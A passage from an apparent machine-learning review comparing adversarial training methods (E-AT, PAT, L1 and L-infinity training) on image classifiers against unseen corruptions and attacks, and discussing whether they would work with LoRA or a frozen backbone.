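| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 20.6% | 25.6% | 33.4% |
| Gabor | 35.0% | 52.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
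| Elastic | 0.2% | 59.4% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 58.6% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 38.7% |
| Average of the eight | 12.2% | 30.5% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Union of the eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 15.9% |

E-AT has the highest average and nearly twice the union accuracy of the best single-norm network. Its seven-point lead over L1 training is too large to attribute to chance in a test of 1,000 images. MAX does about equally well (15.3%), which suggests that the benefit comes from training on several norms rather than from E-AT in particular.

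Much of E-AT's robustness to unseen attacks seems to combine the partial protections of L1 and L-infinity training. L1 training already helps against L0 attacks and patches, which also change a few pixels a lot, while L-infinity training helps against snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion. On six of the eight attacks, E-AT comes within four points of the better of these two methods but doesn't beat it. It clearly exceeds both only on frames and JPEG, and the JPEG result (38.7%, against 25.5% and 5.1%) is hard to explain as a simple combination.

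Fog is an exception to the general improvement, because every network trained on norm attacks is less robust to it than the ordinary network. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks for each picture still defeats E-AT on 84% of pictures. That rate depends on the attack strengths, which Croce and Hein chose to bring out differences between the networks.

Starting E-AT from a PAT network gave no more robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks than starting from a network trained on L-infinity. Before fine-tuning, the PAT network had a union accuracy of 27.7% over the three norms, compared with 5.0% for the L-infinity network. After three epochs of E-AT, the PAT network reached 42.3% and the L-infinity network 43.4%.

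### Which of these would work with a frozen backbone

Among these methods, only HyperAT has results with a mostly frozen backbone, and those results cover only one norm and perturbation budget. E-AT, model soups, PAT and variation regularisation all updated the whole network.

In principle, all of these methods could be used with LoRA. E-AT and PAT change the attack that produces the training images, the two penalties add a term to the loss, and LoRA modules can be trained with either kind of change. PGD would take about as much computation as before, so a LoRA version of E-AT would save memory and storage more than time.

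Whether the gains would persist is harder to predict. E-AT loses a lot of clean accuracy when it starts from an ordinary network, so combining it with LoRA is most promising on a backbone that is already robust to attacks in one norm. The penalties also work only if the trainable weights can affect what is being penalized. Tuning a text prompt for CLIP, for example, can't change the image features, so a penalty on their variation has no effect. A penalty on the class scores would still have a gradient, but the prompt could lower that penalty by making the classes harder to tell apart, which would reduce clean accuracy.
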